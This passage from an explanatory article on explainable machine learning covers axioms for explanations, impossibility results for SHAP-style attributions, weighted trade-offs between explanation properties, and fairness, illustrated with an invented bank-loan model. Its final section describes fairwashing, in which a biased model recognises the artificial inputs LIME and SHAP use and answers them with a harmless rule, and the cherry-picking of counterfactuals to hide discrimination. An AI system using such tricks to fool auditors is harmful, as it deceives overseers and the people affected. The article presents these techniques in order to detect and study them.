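Low income can't explain the refusal, because the referred applicant has a low income too, so the only irreducible reason is the high ratio. By the same argument, the only irreducible reason for the acceptance is the high income. But someone with a high income and a high ratio would fit both reasons, so Coherence fails. The proof needs the referred applicant because, without him, the explainer could attribute the refusal to low income and the acceptance to high income, and nobody could fit both.

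Yes/no decisions do not avoid the problem. The bank's own formula produces it with four applicants:

| Postcode | Income | Ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | £50,000 | 45% | 50 | Refuse |
| South | £50,000 | 45% | 60 | Accept |
| South | £60,000 | 50% | 60 | Accept |
| South | £50,000 | 50% | 55 | Refuse |

The two applicants with a ratio of 45% differ only in postcode, so the northern applicant's postcode is the only irreducible reason for her refusal. The two with a ratio of 50% differ only in income, so an income of £60,000 is the only irreducible reason for accepting one of them. A northern applicant who earns £60,000 would fit both a reason for refusal and a reason for acceptance.

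Feasibility, Coherence and Completeness are incompatible because an explainer with Completeness must list every valid reason, including conflicting ones. The remaining incompatible set is Strong Irreducibility and Strong Completeness, because a full list of sufficient reasons includes some with superfluous conditions.

### Five combinations that work

The explainers below all satisfy Feasibility and Validity, and each satisfies one of the five maximal compatible sets. Together, the five incompatible and five compatible sets determine which of the 256 possible combinations of the other eight axioms are compatible with Feasibility and Validity.

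| What the explainer returns | Other axioms it satisfies | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Every reason that holds in the sample | Success, both kinds of Completeness, Counter-Monotonicity | Coherence, both kinds of Irreducibility, Monotonicity |
| Only the irreducible reasons in the sample | Success, both kinds of Irreducibility | Coherence, both kinds of Completeness, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity |
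| Every reason that holds for all possible applicants | Success, Coherence, Strong Completeness, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity | Completeness, both kinds of Irreducibility |
| Only the reasons that hold for all possible applicants and have no superfluous condition | Success, Coherence, Strong Irreducibility, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity | Irreducibility, both kinds of Completeness |
| Nothing | Coherence, both kinds of Irreducibility, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity | Success, both kinds of Completeness |

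An explainer that checks all possible applicants can always give an explanation, never contradict itself and leave out every condition that is truly superfluous. Its reasons cannot conflict, because an applicant who fitted the reasons for two different decisions would have to receive both, which is impossible. The explainer violates ordinary Irreducibility only because a condition that seems superfluous in the sample may be needed outside it. The three aims therefore conflict only when the explainer has incomplete information about the model.

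A bank that can only check a sample has to give up at least one property. Amgoud and colleagues would give up Irreducibility, because the law may require an explanation and contradictory reasons are erroneous, while a superfluous condition is merely unnecessary. Their own example shows that this choice can make explanations much longer. They explain the classification of 101 zoo animals, each described by 16 features. "Gives milk" is enough to explain why the antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" why the crow is a bird, but these reasons conflict because an animal with both features would fit both. When they kept only reasons that conflict with no other reason, the one they found for the antelope had 14 features, none of which could be removed.

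They got much shorter reasons by training a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on all 101 animals and then explaining the tree. The antelope's reason is "gives milk" again, and the crow's is "has feathers and gives no milk". These reasons are coherent because the tree happens to classify any animal that gives milk as a mammal. A tree that started with feathers could classify a feathered, milk-giving animal as a bird, and the original classifier might call it either a mammal or a bird. Outside the sample, such explanations are faithful to the tree but not necessarily to the classifier.

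### Five kinds of counterfactual

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) applies the same method to counterfactuals, this time considering all possible applicants. Three of its nine axioms are general. Success again requires an answer for everyone, Non-Triviality forbids empty explanations, and Equivalence requires the same explanations for everyone who gets the same decision.

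Another set of three properties suits explanations made of values the applicant already has. Feasibility means the same as before. Coreness allows only values that everyone with that decision shares. Sceptical Validity requires that changing exactly the listed values, in any way, changes the decision.

The last three properties suit explanations that consist of values the applicant could have instead. Novelty excludes the values she has now. Weak Validity requires that putting the new values into her application changes the decision. Strong Validity requires that nobody with those values gets the original decision, and it implies Weak Validity.

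All seven incompatible sets include Success, since an explainer that returns nothing satisfies the other eight axioms. Success is incompatible with each of these combinations:

- **Non-Triviality and Coreness:** people with the same decision may have no value in common.
- **Feasibility and Sceptical Validity:** an applicant may be able to change any of her values slightly without affecting the decision.
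- **Novelty and Strong Validity:** the only guarantee of a different decision may include a value she already has.
- **Feasibility and Weak Validity:** putting her own values back into her application changes nothing.
- **Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty:** an explanation cannot contain only her own values and also none of them, unless it is empty.
- **Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility:** two refused applicants with no value in common cannot share an explanation made of their own values.
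- **Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty:** two applicants with the same decision may cover every possible value between them, which leaves nothing that is new to both.

Some of these conflicts follow directly from the definitions. They matter less as warnings to designers than as a way to separate kinds of explanation, of which Amgoud and Cooper find five:

| Type | What it claims | Axioms that define it | Always exists? |
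|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Nobody who lacks any of these values gets this decision | Coreness, Non-Triviality | No |
| Local necessary | Any change to exactly these values of the applicant's changes her decision | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | No |
| Global sufficient | Nobody with these values gets this decision | Strong Validity | Yes |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | Nobody with these values gets this decision, and all of them are new to the applicant | Novelty, Strong Validity | No |
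| Local sufficient, credulous | Putting these new values into the applicant's case changes her decision | Novelty, Weak Validity | Yes |

"Sufficient" here means sufficient to avoid the decision, whereas an ordinary sufficient reason guarantees it.

For the refused northern applicant, "a ratio of 36%" is a *credulous* explanation, because the value is new to her and would get her the loan. But it doesn't guarantee a loan for other applicants, since someone who earns £20,000 with the same ratio scores at most 54. "An income of £32,000 and a ratio of 36%" does guarantee a loan in any postcode, so it is a *global sufficient* explanation. Removing the income, which she already has, leaves the credulous explanation. "An income of £40,000 and a ratio of 40%" is *sceptical*, because it guarantees a loan in any postcode and both values are new to her.

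She has no necessary explanation of either kind. For example, she could earn £1,000 less, have a ratio one percentage point higher and move to the south, and the bank would still refuse her. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary explanations, when they exist, suit people better because they are usually shorter and fewer. They base this on research into human reasoning, but did not test the five types on people. Necessary explanations will be rare for finely graded features such as income, where a small change seldom affects the decision. They are easier to find if the bank sorts people into a few broad categories.

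Nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce the credulous type. They differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the applicant and the alternative, which the nine axioms don't specify. The advice to earn £70,000 with the ratio unchanged satisfies the same axioms as the advice to reduce the ratio to 36%.

A list of satisfied axioms can also make an explainer look better than it is, because an explainer satisfies any axiom that never applies to it. In Amgoud and Cooper's comparison, all three sufficient types satisfy Sceptical Validity, which concerns people who differ from the applicant in exactly the listed values. The axiom never applies to these types because they list values the applicant doesn't have, and nobody can differ from her in a value she doesn't have.

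### Attributions that satisfy good axioms and mislead

Part of the case for SHAP is that it satisfies certain axioms. Its attributions are additively complete and *linear*, which here means that if a model adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any method with these two properties can do no better than guessing on some questions about how a model behaves near a particular case.

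Two invented models show why. Both add up the effects of their inputs, and they differ only in how they treat the ratio. In model A, each percentage point subtracts one point. In model B, each percentage point between 30% and 40% subtracts two points, and each one above 40% adds one. In both models, a ratio of 45% gives 15 fewer points than the typical ratio of 30%, so any additively complete and linear method must give it an attribution of −15. But lowering the ratio from 45% to 44% adds a point in model A and subtracts one in model B, so an applicant cannot work out from the attribution whether to raise or lower the ratio.

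In the theorem, the user tests which of two behaviours a model has, such as "the score rises with the ratio" or "the score falls with the ratio". The user sees only the attribution and may interpret it by any rule, including a random one. *Sensitivity* is the probability of a correct answer when one behaviour is present, and *specificity* is the probability when the other is, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that their sum cannot exceed 1, the total that a coin toss achieves.

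They assume, first, that the question concerns changes to a feature within a fixed distance and that the baseline includes values outside it. Second, they assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models. The constructed models can then match any attribution by changing their behaviour near baseline values that the applicant's question doesn't cover.

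Because the theorem concerns the least favourable model, it does not show that SHAP misleads people about any particular model. If the applicant knows that the ratio's effect is a straight line, she can infer from an attribution of −15 for 15 percentage points that each percentage point lowers her score by one point. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise this reply in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

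Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients and counterfactuals, which do not depend on additive completeness, are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. The lack of a limit on the model's complexity therefore seems a more basic problem than SHAP's axioms. They suggest giving users further information, such as how robust the model is. Not every limit helps every method, however. Restricting how steeply a model's output can change makes counterfactuals informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still holds under that restriction.

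Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the problem is not confined to contrived models. They state that for at least a quarter of curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 and the slope there have opposite signs. The claim holds for a baseline that averages zero, but not for every baseline their statement allows. With a baseline of 0.8 and n = 2, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the curves, because an attribution reflects local behaviour more when the baseline is closer to the case.

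Their experiments used ten neural networks for each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether each method could show if raising a feature would increase the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a line from the baseline to the case, performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

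Part of this failure probably comes from the rule used to interpret attributions in the experiments, which was that a high attribution is a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule fails even for the bank's formula. An applicant with a ratio of 20% has a ratio attribution of +10, but raising her ratio would lower her score. Someone who knows that the typical ratio is 30% can avoid this mistake. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this diagnosis because no value can then lie below the baseline. The theorem still holds because it covers every way of interpreting an attribution.

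In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw a similar practical lesson from a survey of attribution methods. Attributions are meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline, so they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices.

A more direct solution is to run the model, which would show the bank what happens at a ratio of 44% with one calculation. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated evaluations but acknowledge that many may be needed when many features can change together. In one of their examples, the goal is to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose steepness is limited. A 90% chance of detecting this takes about 20,000 evaluations with ten features and, by the same formula, five with one feature.

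Many attributions together can also support a conclusion that one cannot. Researchers often discard a feature if the average size of its SHAP values over a dataset is small. But *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data and still affect the predictions. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and its outputs on them can cancel the feature's effect.

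Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. If the average is still close to zero, the feature has little effect and researchers can safely discard it. An auditor could check the bank's use of postcodes this way if the bank let her run the model on the artificial applicants that shuffling creates.

### What axioms leave out

An axiom either holds or fails, so an explainer violates Coherence whether its reasons conflict for one conceivable applicant or for half of them. Graded measures can distinguish these cases. For example, Anchors, a method that explains decisions with rules, reports a rule's *precision*, the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision. A reason that holds for 98 out of 100 people violates Validity but has a precision of 98%, which may be good enough for a loan officer who wants a rough guide.

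Axioms also don't limit computation time, so an explainer can satisfy every axiom the bank cares about and still be too slow to use. Amgoud and Cooper prove that when the model is a known logical formula with yes/no features, finding an explanation is NP-hard for four of their five types, so no known algorithm is fast for every formula. Checking a proposed credulous explanation, however, takes only one run of the model.

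Amgoud and Cooper leave out actionability, diversity and fairness, which they see as ways to choose among explanations of the same type. But adding these properties can change which axioms an explainer satisfies. A credulous explanation always exists, but if only a change to the applicant's age would help, an explainer restricted to actionable changes has no explanation to give and violates Success. Accountability is even harder to express as an axiom about explanations, because it depends on whether someone at the bank has to answer for a bad decision.

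The axioms don't mention the reader either. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation as a representation of a model in a particular language, for a particular audience and purpose. They require a claim about what each part of the model does and how the parts combine, supported by evidence that the audience accepts. An explanation can be partial, so they also measure how much of the model such claims cover. By this standard, an attribution of −15 is at most evidence, because it isn't a claim about how the model uses the ratio. "Each percentage point subtracts one point" is a claim that the bank can check, and it is true of model A but false of model B.

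## Choosing a balance of properties for a task

A bank must choose a letter to send even if none can have every property in full. It can discard any letter if another is better on one property and no worse on the rest. The remaining letters form the *Pareto front*. Switching from one of these to any other letter can improve one property only by making another worse.

### Letters on the front

Suppose the bank wants its letter to the refused northern applicant to name few inputs but account for as much of her 29-point gap as possible. It could start with the typical applicant, switch only the named inputs to her values, and see how much of the gap this fails to reproduce. Or it could start with her application, reset only those inputs to typical values, and see how much of the gap remains.

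| Inputs named | Gap missing after switching | Gap left after resetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 |
| Ratio | 14 | 4 |
| Income and postcode | 25 | 15 |
| Ratio and income | 10 | 0 |
| Ratio and postcode | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

"Income and postcode" is not on the front under either measure, because "ratio" alone is a shorter letter and accounts for more. If the bank measures by switching, the front consists of the empty letter, "ratio", "ratio and postcode", and all three. If it measures by resetting, "ratio and income" accounts for everything, so no letter on the front mentions the postcode. The choice of measure can therefore exclude the postcode before anyone has weighed faithfulness against length. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* calls these two kinds of measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and lists them among those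 that can rank the same two explanations differently.

A front can also move as models get larger. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) studied language models that explain their own answers. Asking a model for longer explanations moved it along its front, so that it mentioned more of the influences that mattered but also more that did not. Asking for shorter ones had the opposite effect. Larger models did better on both counts.

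### A weighted sum of losses

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user pick a point on the front by setting weights. They give each property a loss, which is low when an attribution has the property:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared distance between the attributions and the model's slopes.
- **Input stability:** the squared difference between the attributions of two cases, which counts for more the more similar the cases are.
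- **Smoothness:** the squared difference between the attributions of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels in an image.
- **Simplicity:** the sum of the attributions' sizes, ignoring their signs.

Their method multiplies each loss by its weight, adds up the results, and finds the attributions with the lowest total.

Two applicants are enough to see how this works. Suppose the bank adopts a curved formula, in which an extra percentage point on the ratio costs one applicant one point and a very similar applicant three. Call their explanations a and b. The total loss, with a weight of λ on stability, is

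(a − 1)² + (b − 3)² + λ(a − b)²

At the minimum, a − 1 and 3 − b both equal λ(b − a), so the explanations average 2 for every λ and differ by 2/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | Explanations | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 and 2.2 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Very large | Nearly 2 and 2 | Nearly 2 | Nearly 0 |

All of these pairs are on the front. The pair 1 and 2, whose losses are both 1, is not on the front because the pair 1.5 and 2.5 is more faithful and just as stable.

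The first steps away from perfect faithfulness improve stability much more than they reduce faithfulness. Changing the explanations to 1.1 and 2.9 lowers the stability loss by 0.76 and raises the faithfulness loss by only 0.02. *Comparables XAI* (2026), which explains house prices by comparison with similar houses, similarly found that giving more weight to ease of reading generally made explanations less faithful, but sometimes only slightly. Later steps reduce faithfulness more. At λ = 2, an applicant who needs six more points would conclude from "1.8 points per percentage point" that cutting her ratio by 3.4 percentage points is enough, when her true slope means she needs to cut it by six.

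With many applicants the calculation is harder, because each explanation depends on its neighbours, which depend on theirs. Tadesse and colleagues solve this with *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function by assuming that its values at similar inputs are probably close. They treat the model's slope at each sampled input as a noisy measurement of an ideal explanation function. The weights on stability and smoothness determine how strongly the function's values depend on one another. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the most probable function approaches the one that minimises the weighted sum. The bank can then produce explanations for new applicants as they arrive.

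Simplicity does not fit into this regression. Tadesse and colleagues can include it only when they know all the cases in advance, and then they use quadratic programming, a standard way to minimise squared losses under constraints. Their simplicity loss also shrinks the slopes it doesn't remove. The bank's original formula has slopes of 0.5 for income and −1 for the ratio. A simplicity weight of 0.4 shrinks these to 0.3 and −0.8, which makes the explanation less faithful but no shorter. A weight of 1 removes income but also halves the ratio's slope. The effect also depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the slope would be 0.0005, and even a tiny simplicity weight would remove income.

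Tadesse and colleagues correctly say that an explanation can do best on all four properties only if the model is linear, but linearity is not enough. Without the joint penalty, the bank's formula is linear. The slopes 0.5 and −1 are then perfectly faithful and the same for everyone, so faithfulness doesn't conflict with stability. But the simplicity loss is 1.5, and the smoothness loss is above zero if the bank counts income and the ratio as similar features. Slopes closer to zero would lower both losses but would be less faithful. All four losses can reach their minimum only if the model gives everyone the same score.

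### Mixing explanations and searching for them

An older approach is to combine the explanations that existing methods produce. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) did this for one property at a time and called for methods that handle several. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) took a weighted average of several attributions and chose the weights separately for each case to minimise a loss for faithfulness, stability or both.

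They prove that the loss of a weighted average of attributions equals the weighted average of the separate losses minus a term for how much the attributions disagree. Suppose the correct attribution is 2 and two explainers give 1 and 4. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Mixing the explainers equally gives an attribution of 2.5, with a squared error of only 0.25, because they err in opposite directions. Giving the first explainer twice the weight of the second gives exactly 2. But if the explainers gave 3 and 4, no mixture could do better than 3.

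Decker and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers. The table gives results for one of them, ResNet18, on 500 images. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Explanation | Instability | Infidelity | Change in confidence after removing the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method for each measure | 3.61 | 3.14 | −3.09 |
| Mixture chosen for faithfulness | 5.73 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
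| Mixture chosen for both | 3.62 | 2.83 | −3.30 |
| Mixture chosen for stability | 3.27 | 2.97 | −3.36 |

Infidelity and the last column both measure faithfulness. The mixture chosen for both properties scores almost as well on infidelity as the one chosen for faithfulness alone. The mixture chosen for stability is the most faithful by the measure in the last column. So for this network, the trade-off is mild on the first measure and absent on the second.

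Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*, search for the whole front at once, which produces a set of explanations instead of a single one. Their genetic algorithm varies and recombines a starting population of explanations and keeps the ones that do well on faithfulness, stability and simplicity. On eight datasets, they report better results than six existing methods on all three properties.

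Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with the mixtures and the genetic search on simple mathematical functions. The mixtures could not reach parts of the front that their components did not span, and the genetic search left gaps or sometimes failed to reach the front. On small problems, their method took almost no time, compared with 33 seconds for the mixtures and 41 for the genetic search. It is slower when it needs quadratic programming.

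They also varied the amount of noise in SmoothGrad, which many people use to make explanations more stable. When the model computed x³, more noise made the explanations less faithful and no more stable. This is because the slope is 3x², and averaging it over noise with variance δ² gives 3x² + 3δ². The noise therefore adds 3δ² to every explanation and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

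The comparison favours the method because it scores each explanation on the same losses that the method minimises. The stability loss in these tests also treats every pair of cases as equally similar, however far apart they are. As a result, an explanation on the front is a mixture of the case's own slopes and the average slopes over all cases. Choosing the mixture therefore has more to do with whether to explain one decision or the model in general than with stability as a refused applicant would understand it.

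### Which property helps with which task

Nobody can weight the properties sensibly without knowing what the reader needs. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested four kinds of attribution. One was as faithful as possible. The others had to be short, stable or both, and were then as faithful as that allowed. The researchers first ran a simulation with small decision trees in place of people, which predicted 17 differences between the four kinds. They then recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, with a median of ten for each combination of task and explanation. The participants assessed imaginary aliens so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They practised on ten cases with answers and then judged 30 more.

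| Task | Equivalent at the bank | Best in the simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a forbidden feature | An inspector checks whether the postcode affected a decision | Faithful | Faithful beat all the others |
| Predict the effect of a change | An applicant asks whether a lower ratio would help | Stable | Stable beat short; among the better half of participants, it beat all the others |
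| Predict the output | A loan officer guesses the decision | Faithful and short, equally | Faithful beat short-and-stable; among the better half, it also beat stable |
| Predict the output in a hurry | The same, with a queue waiting | Short | No significant differences; among the better half, short beat faithful |

Seven of the 17 predicted differences appeared among all participants and 13 among the higher-scoring half of each group, and none was reversed. The 13 deserve less confidence than the seven because they rest on only five people from each group of ten, and selecting people by score makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. Nofshin and colleagues also designed the models to create trade-offs and chose many of the test questions because the simulation had shown a difference on them. The study therefore shows that the best property can depend on the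 task, but not how much the choice matters in ordinary use.

Several participants who received stable explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the practice cases. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes may be easier to ignore. If so, stability helped by making a useless explanation easy to recognise, which is a poor reason to give stability more weight.

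Results for images are less consistent. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for three experiments and analysed about 240 in each. Participants studied images with a model's outputs and, in most groups, an attribution map, then predicted the model's outputs for new images without a map. One model told huskies from wolves largely by the background. After three rounds of training, participants who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, the best method, predicted 84% of its outputs correctly, while those who had seen no maps predicted 63%. The gains were smaller on a task with leaves, and no method helped on a task with two species of fox.

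Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the fox images because they show which parts of an image the model uses but not what it detects there, a limitation that greater faithfulness would not fix.

Tadesse and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people looking for bias need smoothness more than faithfulness. But Colin and colleagues measured complexity, not smoothness. They based it on how far a standard image format could compress each map, and found a strong link with usefulness in only one experiment. Smooth maps do compress well, but the six methods differed in many other ways.

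*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by changing only faithfulness. The study showed 200 people graphs of invented data, with highlighting that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part the simulated AI used. Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the two may still differ. Lower faithfulness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the highlighting, and many failed to work it out even at 100%.

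If usefulness falls in steps like this, a weighted sum is a poor guide to it, because the sum rewards any reduction in a loss, even one that would benefit no reader. Asking readers to rate the explanations does not solve the problem either, because participants' ratings matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct.

### Who sets the weights

In practice, software developers often decide how much weight each property gets. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which selects a few explanations to represent many, gives coverage and faithfulness equal weight by default and reports that the results were not overly sensitive to this choice. *o-MEGA* (2025) lets the user favour faithfulness or plausibility before the search begins.

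In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) let users choose how much weight to give faithfulness, interpretability and stability when explaining models that classify networks such as molecules. The user also supplies a library of familiar patterns that defines interpretability, so the same explanation can score differently for a chemist and a layperson. The three weights are not fully independent. The stability score gives more credit for resembling explanations that are themselves faithful and interpretable, so raising its weight also rewards the other two properties.

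The bank's choice of letter is sensitive to the weight λ. Suppose the bank measures the gap by switching and adds a penalty of λ points for each input named. With λ = 8, the best letter to the northern applicant names her ratio and postcode, but with λ = 12 it names only her ratio. A manager who prefers not to discuss postcodes can choose 12 and call it a preference for short letters. The applicant could hardly object to a number she never sees, but she could object if the bank had to publish the letters on the front and explain why it chose the one she received.

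Weights can also unintentionally rule out a letter. If the joint penalty were 20 points instead of ten, the gap would be 39 points. Naming the ratio would reduce it to 24, and naming both the ratio and the postcode would reduce it to four. The one-reason letter would still be on the front, but no value of λ would select it, because the two-reason letter beats it when λ is below 20 and the empty letter beats it when λ is above 15. This cannot happen with the losses that Tadesse and colleagues use, but it can when the choice is between separate items, such as reasons in a letter or pieces of a molecule.

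A fixed limit avoids this problem. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) maximises faithfulness only among explanations that meet two limits. An explanation may use at most five features, and its formula must give the model's exact output for the case being explained. LIME broke the second limit in all 160 test cases.

Limits also suit some moral requirements better than weights do. Subhash and colleagues describe a version of LIME that adds a weighted penalty for unfairness to its losses for faithfulness and complexity. With such a weight, a large enough gain in brevity can offset the unfairness of an explanation. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns object to trading an ethical obligation for a technical gain without a moral argument for doing so. The sum also runs over all cases, so the bank could offset misinforming one applicant by sending slightly better letters to everyone else. If each applicant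 has a right to know that her postcode counted against her, better letters to other people do not satisfy that right.

Not every moral consideration is a right of this kind. A short, clear letter also treats applicants well, but the bank can reasonably weigh that against a little more detail. Rights can also conflict with other fixed limits. If the bank must name the postcode whenever it mattered and may give only one reason, the northern applicant's letter can mention only her postcode, which on its own accounts for none of the gap. Raising the limit to two reasons would let the bank add her ratio.

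## Fairness of a system and of its explanations

A letter that names the northern applicant's postcode lets her know that it counted against her, but not whether the bank was right to count it. Discussions of fairness and explanation mix up three things. *System fairness* is whether the bank's decisions treat people fairly. *Explanation fairness* is whether explanations are equally good for different groups, such as northern and southern applicants. *Perceived fairness* is whether people believe the bank treated them fairly.

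Fair decisions, equally good explanations and perceived fairness can each exist without the others. If the postcode penalty is unfair, deleting it makes the bank's decisions fairer, but the explanations stay unequal if the bank keeps an explainer that works badly for northern applicants. Applicants who receive the form letter about debt ratios may well believe the bank treated them fairly, because they have never heard of the penalty. Perceived fairness therefore differs from the epistemic facet in Langer and colleagues' model, which requires that a person can tell how fair the system is.

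### Fair by which measure?

Researchers usually measure a system's fairness by comparing outcomes between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews the standard criteria. *Demographic parity* requires a bank to accept the same share of loan applicants from each group. *Equalized odds* requires it to accept the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. *Predictive parity* requires the same share of accepted applicants to repay in each group.

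These criteria conflict when the groups have different *base rates*, which here means different shares of people who would repay. Suppose the bank accepts 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both parts of the city:

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Accepted | 76 | 55 |
| Accepted and repay | 72 (95% of those accepted) | 45 (82% of those accepted) |

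Equalized odds holds, but the other two criteria fail. The bank could satisfy those two instead by accepting 50 people from each group, of whom 45 in each group would repay. It would then accept 90% of the northern applicants who would repay but only 56% of the southern ones, so equalized odds would fail.

No model that accepts any applicants can meet all three criteria. With these base rates, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the bank accepts the same share of future defaulters as of future repayers. Its decisions would then be no better than random selection, and 80% of the accepted southern applicants would repay but only 50% of the northern ones.

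This conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. As Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) recount in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, had tested it for predictive parity. ProPublica journalists then showed that it violated equalized odds, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The same software could satisfy the first criterion and violate the second, and an explanation of its predictions would not have settled which criterion a court should use.

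### Where explanations can help

Deck and colleagues distinguish eight aims that people have in mind when they ask for fairness, and match each with information that could serve it:

| Aim | When it matters | Information that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness understanding | Defining the problem | Existing differences between groups; conflicts between criteria |
| Data fairness | Collecting data, choosing features | Who is in the data; which records distort the model |
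| Formal fairness | Building and testing the model | Outcomes by group; features that drive a gap |
| Perceived fairness | Testing and use | An account people can compare with their own idea of fairness |
| Fairness with human oversight | Use | Similar cases; the model's uncertainty |
| Empowering fairness | After a decision | Counterfactuals; whom to contact; how to appeal |
| Long-term fairness | After deployment | Changes in outcomes over time |
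| Informational fairness | Throughout | Truthful information about all of the above |

The mapping helps in working out what to ask for, but it doesn't show that SHAP or LIME can achieve these aims. Deck and colleagues count anything that helps someone understand the system as an explanation, including descriptions of the data and plain outcome statistics, so much of the table requires no account of how the model works. But they warn developers not to treat feature attributions as proof of fairness. An attribution of zero to a protected feature such as race is weak evidence of fairness, because other features may stand in for it. Evidence that a model uses race doesn't prove that the model is unfair either, since whether using race is wrong depends on the setting.

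Some questions about fairness concern matters outside the model. Mattioli and colleagues name several, including who framed the problem and who holds power over whom. A regulator could not learn from even a perfect explanation of the bank's score whether the bank should have closed its northern branches.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

An inspector who judges the model by its explanations can badly misjudge its fairness if the explanations are unfaithful where the model treats groups differently. Suppose the bank publishes a simplified formula that keeps the usual deductions for income and ratio but omits the postcode penalty, the only rule that treats northern applicants differently. The formula is exact for every southern applicant, and for northern ones with a ratio of 40% or less. If one applicant in ten is northern, and the penalty changes the decision for three in ten of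 those, the formula gives the same decision as the model for 97% of applicants.

Aïvodji and colleagues named this danger in *Fairwashing* (2019) and showed that someone can produce such explanations on purpose. Their algorithm lists many simple rule-based imitations of a model and looks for ones that are faithful on average and look fair. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a biased model could also fool LIME and SHAP. Both explainers run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person. A dishonest bank could build a model that recognises these cases and applies a harmless rule to them, but applies a biased rule to real applicants. The explainers would then describe the harmless rule.

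Later researchers looked for ways to detect fairwashing. One is to collect many equally faithful imitations of the model and measure how much their apparent fairness varies. Another is to compare faithfulness between groups, which would expose the simplified formula because it matches all southern decisions but only 70% of northern ones. However, any imperfect imitation will fit some groups better than others, so a gap doesn't prove dishonesty. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* and report that nobody can eliminate fairwashing in general.

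Their own work concerns a harder case, in which every explanation is true. Another northern applicant has an income of £50,000 and a ratio of 45%. She scores 50, and the bank refuses her. She would have got the loan with a ratio of 40%. She would also have got it with a southern postcode, which would have raised her score to exactly 60. Both counterfactuals are correct and each changes one feature, so the bank can always send the one about the ratio and never mention postcodes.

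Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not the best one under the provider's own ranking. An auditor can check for this only if she knows the ranking, and the provider can choose a ranking after seeing the options. In one of their examples, a lender prefers explanations that change few features, and the top-ranked one would reveal that gender mattered. But the lender can switch to a reasonable distance measure that ranks an explanation without gender first.

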